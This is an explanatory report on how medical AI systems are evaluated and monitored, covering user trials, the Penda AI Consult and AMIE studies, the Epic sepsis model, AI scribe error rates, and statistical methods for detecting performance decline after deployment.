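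The team would also write rollback rules before release. If clinicians find that performance has fallen below a set level, the hospital returns to the old version, even if the judge's scores have risen. If the judge also blocks unsafe answers, the hospital needs a tested fallback before switching the judge off.

The evidence needed would depend on the risk. A small, easily reversed change might need only the blinded comparison and a monitored release. For high-risk uses that involve open-ended clinical judgment, a model trained on judge scores would remain investigational until a prospective study supported it. The perspective suggests that manufacturers with a PCCP document this independent evaluation under the plan's modification protocol. The FDA's guidance on PCCPs sets no validation thresholds for AI judges.

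These safeguards would be expensive. Having three clinicians grade both versions on 500 cases would require 3,000 grades and cost $15,000 to $30,000 at $5 to $10 per grade. A developer that released a version every month would pay $180,000 to $360,000 a year and might need 6,000 new cases. Some developers would therefore update less often, which would delay improvements. According to the perspective, the feasibility and benefits of its proposals still need testing.

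### The volume of text

The case for relying more on AI judges is that clinicians cannot review everything medical AI produces. The perspective reports that one vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. At two minutes per note, checking them all would take about 830 full-time clinicians. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, describe human review as a bottleneck and judges as essential for testing at scale. Judges can grade thousands of conversations with simulated patients who hold back details until the assistant asks. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues still want experts to validate the judges and review difficult cases.

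They also suggest that automated checks could clear low-risk outputs and send uncertain ones to clinicians. This would save a lot of work, but a missing allergy would not trigger a referral if the judge failed to detect it. Clinicians would therefore also need to review a random sample of the notes that the judge passed.

The volume of notes is a convincing reason to use AI graders for daily screening but a much weaker one for release decisions, because the 3,000 grades in the example above would be enough whether the scribe went on to write a thousand notes or a million. People can also review a random sample of passed notes, since reading 300 takes about ten hours. But even if all 300 are safe, the rate of unsafe notes could still be as high as 1%, which would allow thousands of unsafe notes in a week when the scribe writes a million.

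## Trials and simulations with clinicians and patients

Clinicians and AI judges can grade what a system writes, but a patient's outcome also depends on how people use the system. A patient may leave out an important symptom or ignore correct advice, and a doctor may catch the system's mistake or follow it. Whenever a person's actions can affect the outcome, researchers need to test the person and the model together, because the model's score alone does not show how well the two will perform.

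### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in a medical scenario at home, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Control participants could use any method they normally would, and most used internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

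When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

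Models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because participants described the scenario incompletely. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Participants also failed to use many of the correct suggestions they received. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of these were correct. Participants' final answers were only slightly more accurate, with 39% of the conditions they listed being correct.

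The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants were not ill, and the fear that comes with real illness might make people describe their symptoms better or worse. The models date from 2024, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether users would benefit.

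*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an assistant identifies diagnoses more accurately when it interviews the user. In the experiment, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app were randomly assigned to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. In the baseline version, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the user led the conversation. The other four versions asked for more information, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. An answer counted as accurate if the assistant's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a clinician.

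Doctors have long relied on such interviews. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and interview matched the final one in 66 cases. But *SymptomAI* scored only the assistant's list, so it does not show whether interviewing also helps users draw the right conclusion from that list.

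### Why simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment in 300 conversations with a language model playing the participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the human results. Their scores also did little to predict which scenarios people would find hard. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated. For choosing an action, when simulated users scored 30 percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 6 to 10 points higher.

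One likely reason is that simulated users are too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did. More recent evidence suggests that better models do not solve this. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares psychiatric patients simulated by 17 models with real respondents who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients' answers varied less, by a factor of 1.5 to 11, and none of larger models, reasoning or different prompts eliminated the difference.

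Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults cheaply. An assistant that misses an emergency when a simulated patient describes it clearly will probably miss it when a real patient describes it badly. Success with simulated patients is much weaker evidence that the assistant will succeed with real ones.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its tool AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's entries in the patient's record during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

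In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the introduction of an AI decision support tool in 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given access to half the clinicians in each clinic, which left 57 with the tool and 49 without. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

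| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The later results imply that the tool cut treatment errors from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%.

GPT-4o was the default model throughout, so the improvement over time probably came from changes to the tool and its rollout. At first, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the control group, for whom AI Consult ran with its warnings hidden. During the first month, Penda adjusted the prompts and warning thresholds and cut the average response time to under three seconds. It then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of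 visits with unresolved red warnings fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group. Some of the difference between the two periods may be due to chance, because their confidence intervals overlap.

The physicians rated written records, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the gain may be better documentation rather than better care. When GPT-4.1 graded the records, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians had adapted their notes to an AI reader. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

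Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Some outcome measures may also make bad care look good, such as whether patients sought care elsewhere. Patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%).

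### The later randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in a trial designed around patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They randomized the 103 clinicians instead of the patients, because clinicians would carry what they learned from the tool over to their next patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the researchers assumed that 9,000 patients would provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones.

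The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group but 9% of the control group.

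The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible. An expert panel again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI Consult improves clinicians' documented decisions, but not that it improves patients' health.

Clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. The panel considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed 19.5% fully and another 57.3% in part. Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the difference between groups. Enrollment began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult that spring and kept what they had learned.

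### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's diagnostic system AMIE with 100 patients of a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the doctor then received the transcript. Another physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

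The supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, though they added a clarification or correction in three. The true rate of needed stops could still be as high as 3%. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and people who needed emergency care, so it does not show whether AMIE would recognize an emergency.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, and ranked it first for 55. Blinded physicians found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the doctors could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

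The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved care. In February 2026, Google announced a nationwide randomized study with the telemedicine company Included Health, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026).

### Actors and shadow deployment

Earlier tests of AMIE used trained actors as patients, a method the FDA includes among its five forms of clinical confirmation. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, for example, compares AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios that each span several visits. Actors can present the same case to every doctor and system, including emergencies too dangerous to test on patients. These tests can show whether a system asks the right questions and gives sound advice, but not how patients will respond to it. In Boston,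 real patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest.

Shadow deployment uses real cases, so it can show how often a system would raise an alert and whether the alert would be correct, but not whether clinicians would act on it. Hiding alerts from clinicians also raises an ethical problem. In the first Penda study, AI Consult ran in shadow mode and raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain. The clinician saw none of them, and the patient later died. Visible alerts might not have been enough, since an infant in the AI group also died after several red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen because the display was still unreliable.

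### Overreliance and loss of skill

Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, as experienced radiologists did in the mammography study described earlier. Whether the system still improves a doctor's accuracy overall depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly alone, 95% when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the AI is right on 90% of scans, the radiologist's accuracy rises to 89.5%. If an update reduces the AI's accuracy to 70%, the radiologist's falls to 78.5%, below the 80% achieved alone.

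Clinicians' loss of skill shows only when they work without the AI. Agweyu and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised the concern that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy may have lost skill. An observational study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from other changes over the same period.

The first Penda study suggests that clinicians can also learn from using a tool. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but did not fall in the control group. Clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or only to write notes that did not trigger red alerts. Because the tool stayed on, the study did not test how they would do without it. A direct test would switch it off for a random half of its regular users and compare their errors with those of clinicians who had never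 used it.

### When a trial lasts longer than the version

The later Penda trial enrolled patients for 12 weeks, but the journal accepted the paper more than ten months after enrollment ended. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" because newer models are likely to do better. The version they tested is also uncertain, because the paper names the May 2025 release of GPT-4o but enrollment began on April 22.

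The Boston researchers disclosed that they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because responses were slow. They expected little loss of performance. No chat with either model needed a safety stop, but each model was used in only about 50 chats. The true rate of safety stops could therefore be as high as 6% for each model, compared with 3% when the chats are pooled.

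Researchers can handle new versions in four main ways.

| Design | What happens to new versions | What the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | They wait until the trial ends | The tested version, with similar users and a similar rollout |
| Prespecified updates | They replace the old version if they pass tests fixed in advance | The product under that update policy, averaged over the versions used |
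| Adaptive platform trial | They join a continuing trial as new groups, and weak versions leave under preset rules | Each version, compared with control patients from the same period |
| Randomization between versions | Some participants get the old version and others the new one | The difference between those two versions |

Freezing the model version gives the clearest result, but that result may be out of date by the time it is available. Freezing suits short trials and products whose supplier guarantees access to the old model.

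Allowing prespecified updates during a trial resembles a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and is closer to how a hospital would use the product. But the average result across versions can hide a harmful one. If version 1 prevents ten treatment failures per 1,000 patients and version 2 causes six, a trial with equal numbers on each will show a net two prevented per 1,000. Researchers should therefore also report results by version, although each version will have fewer patients.

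An adaptive platform trial does not have to start again for every release, because several versions of an AI can share one control group. Each version's patients must be compared with control patients from the same period. If version 2 enters after the flu season, its patients may recover faster than last winter's control patients regardless of the AI. Such a trial needs permanent staff and funding, and there will be little evidence on rare harms for a version removed early.

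Randomizing between versions works well when the outcome is common, as in *SymptomAI*, where the versions differed in how they questioned users. It does not show whether either version is better than care without AI. It is also impractical for detecting small differences in rare outcomes. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients per version, before accounting for similarities among patients of the same clinician. At the Penda trial's pace, enrollment would take about three and a half years.

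### New trials or bridging from laboratory tests

The case for a new trial of every major version is that laboratory results can fail to predict what people will do. In Bean and colleagues' study, for some scenarios, models scored above 80% on related exam questions while fewer than 20% of their users gave correct answers. At Penda, AI Consult's effect appeared to change greatly even though the model stayed the same. People might also use a new version differently if it responds more slowly or sounds more confident, even if its medical knowledge is better.

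The alternative is bridging, or carrying over an earlier trial's result when laboratory tests show that the new version does at least as well on the same cases. Supporters can point out that a trial for every version would keep patients on outdated models. Laboratory tests can also include thousands of dangerous situations too rare to appear in most trials.

Bridging is reasonable when an update doesn't change the users, the task or how the system presents its advice. A new model for AI Consult could first be run on stored records, and physicians could compare its alerts with the old model's. A short trial could then test whether clinicians still respond to the alerts. But bridging can only carry over a benefit that an earlier trial established, and neither Penda study established that patients got better. A larger change needs new evidence from people. Google tested a newer video version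 of AMIE with patient actors and states that it needs more research before clinical use. The Boston results for text chats would not be enough to support the video version, because patients would show symptoms on camera and follow instructions for a physical exam.

Laboratory tests are a poor guide to how well assistants that advise the public will work in practice, because much of the drop in performance arises in the interaction between the user and the model. Studies with users need not take years. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks and paid participants about £2,900 in total. A developer could afford to repeat such a study for every major version, and reserve longer trials for claims about patients' health and for systems that take on riskier tasks.

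## Observation of systems in use

A trial follows a system for weeks or months, but hospitals may use it for years, on patients unlike those in the trial. One well-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, so its accuracy can't be used to judge today's AI. The case is still relevant because of how the model's weaknesses came to light and how long hospitals took to respond.

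### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own health system. The model's AUC was 0.63, and guessing would give 0.5. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About 12% of the alerts were correct.

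Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between that figure and the Michigan team's lower result largely to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US public health authorities and did not count alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

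In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and that hospitals need to tune the model before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more patients. It could not have improved the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model had identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but the model produced about 38 alerts for each of those patients.

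Another 2021 study, at the MetroHealth system in Cleveland, linked Epic's warnings to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes, according to Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The two results are compatible, because a mediocre model can still help if staff have a good routine for acting on its alerts. But in later research, the model did no better than chance when given only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model may therefore have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

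Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the alert threshold separately for each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

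| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they came too early to score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 on every measure at every site. Version 1 ran silently in the background, so clinicians saw only version 2's alerts. Those alerts may account for part of version 2's lead, because the study's definition of sepsis required clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

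### Why one validation does not cover every hospital

The table shows three ways in which a result from one hospital can mislead another. First, the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. A threshold of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught less than 60%.

Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, which describes research on more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems when patients are very sick. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that version 1's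 AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations.

Local routines also affect how soon version 2's scores can be used, because Epic advises against using them in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they obtain one. If the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that the study left out are counted as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%. All four health systems had also fine-tuned version 2 on their own records, so the study tested four variants of the model and can't show how version 2 performs without fine-tuning.

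### Recalls and prior clinical testing

A hospital without the staff for such a study might check recalls for signs of trouble. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

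The newer *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives weaker support for that link. It counted 43 recalled devices out of 903. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. After adjustment for such differences, the estimated one-year risk of recall for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely.

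Neither analysis shows that clinical testing prevents recalls. Manufacturers that test more may also build better products, and a recall can concern a cable or a label rather than the AI model. A recall also requires someone to notice a fault, so a device may have no recalls only because no one checked it.

### Why adverse-event reports miss gradual decline

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to an FDA database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports for a set of 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date. The database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an error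 rate from it.

Better forms would not solve the main problem, which is that each report concerns one patient. If a model gives a patient an 80% risk of a disease and the patient is healthy, the model has not malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but a report on any one of them would not show this. Babic and colleagues therefore propose quarterly reports on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance.

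### Errors in notes from AI scribes

One of the few direct checks of generative products is a census of three commercial AI scribes by Fox and colleagues, part of the same work as their experiments with grading instructions. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements.

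This left 618 confirmed errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. Between them, they also judged the 13 rejected errors mentioned earlier to be errors, so they may have tended to agree that any flagged passage was wrong. The 31.3% rate also depends on the mix of consultations, since it ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% between sources. The products had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply a name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, the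 rate falls to 24.8%.

The census tested products on sale, but not in live care, so it does not show how many errors a clinician would correct before signing or whether any patient would be harmed.

About a fifth of the notes in Fox and colleagues' study dated from June and the rest from August, but none of the three products gave the researchers a version identifier, so they could not have confirmed it if a supplier had replaced the underlying model in between. Google did replace a hosted model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, during Kelly and colleagues' evaluation, but it did so openly and the evaluation was not medical. A hospital that suspects an unannounced change in a medical product needs dated outputs from fixed test cases as evidence.

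### How to monitor a system

Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia classifier on 2,000 X-rays a month, 20 of them from patients with pneumonia. It could monitor the classifier in six steps.

1. Software compares incoming images and patients with those in the validation data. This needs no diagnoses, so it can reveal a new X-ray machine within days. It cannot show whether accuracy has changed.
2. Software tracks the outputs. If the classifier normally marks 11% of images and suddenly marks 16%, someone should find out why.
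3. Radiologists read a random sample of marked and unmarked images without seeing the classifier's output.
4. Staff match the outputs with final diagnoses as these become known, and calculate sensitivity and the share of marks that are correct.
5. The hospital compares the results with an alarm threshold that it set before the classifier went into use.
6. A named person responds to an alarm by checking the data feed, warning staff, and restoring an earlier version or switching the classifier off if necessary.

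A generalist assistant needs the same steps with different measures. The hospital could track the topics of questions, how often the assistant refuses to answer or recommends emergency care, and clinicians' ratings of sampled conversations. A single dangerous answer should trigger a review, even if there has been no statistical alarm. The plan should also allow for retiring the model, because some models deteriorate beyond repair, as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes.

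### How long an alarm takes

Let p₀ be the sensitivity the hospital expects and p₁ the lower value it wants to detect. The number of patients with the disease that it needs is about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is about 69. At 20 pneumonia patients a month, reaching that number takes three and a half months if every diagnosis becomes known. In that time the classifier misses about 14 patients instead of seven.

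The hospital could raise an alarm at 12 or more missed cases out of 69. The chance of a false alarm would be 4%, and the chance of detecting the fall would be 75%, slightly below the target because the alarm threshold must be a whole number of cases. Smaller declines take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% requires about 670 patients, or nearly three years.

Checking more often raises the risk of false alarms. If the hospital ran a separate 5% test every month, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a common solution. In this example, every missed case adds 0.69 to a running total and every detected case subtracts 0.12, but the total never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total crosses a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare. A sudden run of missed cases can trigger the alarm well before the 69th patient.

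Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart whose limit controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. They tested it on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was locked, while a continually retrained version of the model stayed well calibrated.

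### Missing diagnoses

The calculation assumes that the hospital eventually learns about every case of pneumonia. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) identifies the scarcity of confirmed diagnoses as a central obstacle to monitoring. If half the diagnoses are missing at random, detection takes twice as long. If they are missing for reasons related to the classifier, monitoring can also give the wrong answer.

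Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 80%, so the classifier marks 16 of the month's 20 pneumonia patients. Doctors follow up every marked patient, but learn the diagnosis of only two of the four unmarked ones. The hospital then counts 16 detected cases out of 18, an apparent sensitivity of 89%, and concludes that sensitivity has barely changed.

Random review of unmarked images corrects this bias, but slowly. Nearly 1,800 images a month are unmarked, and four of them show pneumonia. A radiologist who reads 200 of them at random each month will find a missed case about once every two months. Reading more images from patients who later returned with a cough or fever would find more missed cases, but the hospital would have to weight the results to estimate sensitivity correctly.

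### Treatment that hides a decline

The feedback loops described earlier also distort monitoring, because a prevented event makes a correct alarm look false. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and a model flags 90 of them. Doctors treat the flagged patients and save half. The records then show 55 patients who deteriorated, 45 of them flagged, for an apparent sensitivity of 82%. Later the model gets worse and flags only 80 of 100 such patients, and doctors have stopped acting on its alarms. Apparent sensitivity is now 80%, a fall of only two points, although true sensitivity has fallen by 10.

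*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep a good AUC while the decisions based on it harm patients, and that a lower AUC after release can be a sign of benefit. A hospital that switched off every model with a falling AUC might therefore lose some that were helping patients.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, compare several remedies. Hiding the model's output for randomly chosen patients gives a clean comparison, but it becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on the model. Monitoring patients' health directly measures what matters, but it can't distinguish a bad model from an ignored one or from an ineffective treatment. Their own method estimates how many events the model's alarms prevented and adds them back:

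true share of correct alarms = observed share + (events prevented / number of alarms)

If 30 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate and the alarms prevented another 20 cases, 50 would have deteriorated without the alarms. In simulations, correcting for prevented cases gave estimates that closely tracked true performance. But the correction requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which rests on assumptions a hospital cannot fully test. It also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, which excludes most uses of a generalist assistant.

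Feng and colleagues instead monitor only patients who received standard care, and check whether patients with the same predicted risk still have the same outcomes. This works if the reasons for treating patients are in the records, or if any bias from unrecorded reasons stays constant. When clinicians trust a model enough to treat nearly everyone it flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain, and changes take longer to detect.

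### A changed system or changed patients

After an alarm, the hospital needs to know what changed. It can rerun a fixed set of stored cases through the complete product and compare the outputs with those from the day of release. For a language model, it has to repeat the runs to allow for normal variation.

| Fixed stored cases | Recent patients | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Worse results | Patients, equipment, treatment or record-keeping changed |
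| Different outputs | Worse results | The system changed, and the patients may have changed too |
| Different outputs | Similar results | The system changed, but any harm is not yet visible |

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied an unchanged risk formula used in the US Veterans Health Administration to more than 5 million veterans a year. The formula flags the tenth of veterans with the highest predicted risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Its performance was stable before the pandemic, but between the first and last years studied, the share of flags that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false flags.

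Most of that decline occurred because hospitalization and death became less common, not because the predictions got worse. The formula flagged about 48% of the veterans who went on to be hospitalized or die, both at the start and at the end. But the share of veterans with these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the formula still flagged a tenth of all veterans. That alone would have lowered the share of correct flags to about 14.4%. Flagging fewer people might be a better response than retraining.

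Input monitoring, such as the drift score of Afdideh and colleagues, can miss cases where patients look the same but the meaning of their data has changed.

### Who pays and who bears the risk

The FDA's proposal to accept less evidence before approval in exchange for more afterward depends on monitoring that hospitals and manufacturers mostly do not yet do. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that re-evaluation is rarely funded and even more rarely required. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance says manufacturers should have a monitoring plan, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, but draft guidance does not bind them.

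Supporters of the exchange can point out that evidence before approval is already thin and often uninformative. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives its count in the title. Epic had used 405,000 patient encounters to develop and test its first sepsis model, and more data with the same definition of sepsis would not have revealed the problem Michigan found. Only use at other hospitals could show how the model performed there.

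However, the benefits and burdens fall on different people. The manufacturer gains earlier sales. The hospital supplies the records and the clinicians' time, and must address the consent and privacy questions that Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) raises. Patients bear the risk until monitoring triggers an alarm, usually without knowing that the evidence is incomplete. In the pneumonia example, about seven extra patients go undiagnosed before the hospital has enough cases to detect the decline.

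Pooling data would greatly reduce that number. If 100 such hospitals each monitored the classifier separately, about 700 extra patients would go undiagnosed before each hospital had its 69 cases. Together, the hospitals see 69 pneumonia patients in about a day, so they could detect a fault common to all of them after seven extra missed cases, plus those missed while diagnoses are being confirmed. The manufacturer is best placed to run and pay for pooled monitoring, since it serves all the hospitals and profits from the product. Each hospital would still need its own checks, because a pooled average can hide a failure at one site.

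Someone also has to act on the results. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data, so that the company, rather than patients, would bear the consequences of missing evidence. The Epic model shows why a deadline may be necessary. More than 100 healthcare organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the release of a better version.
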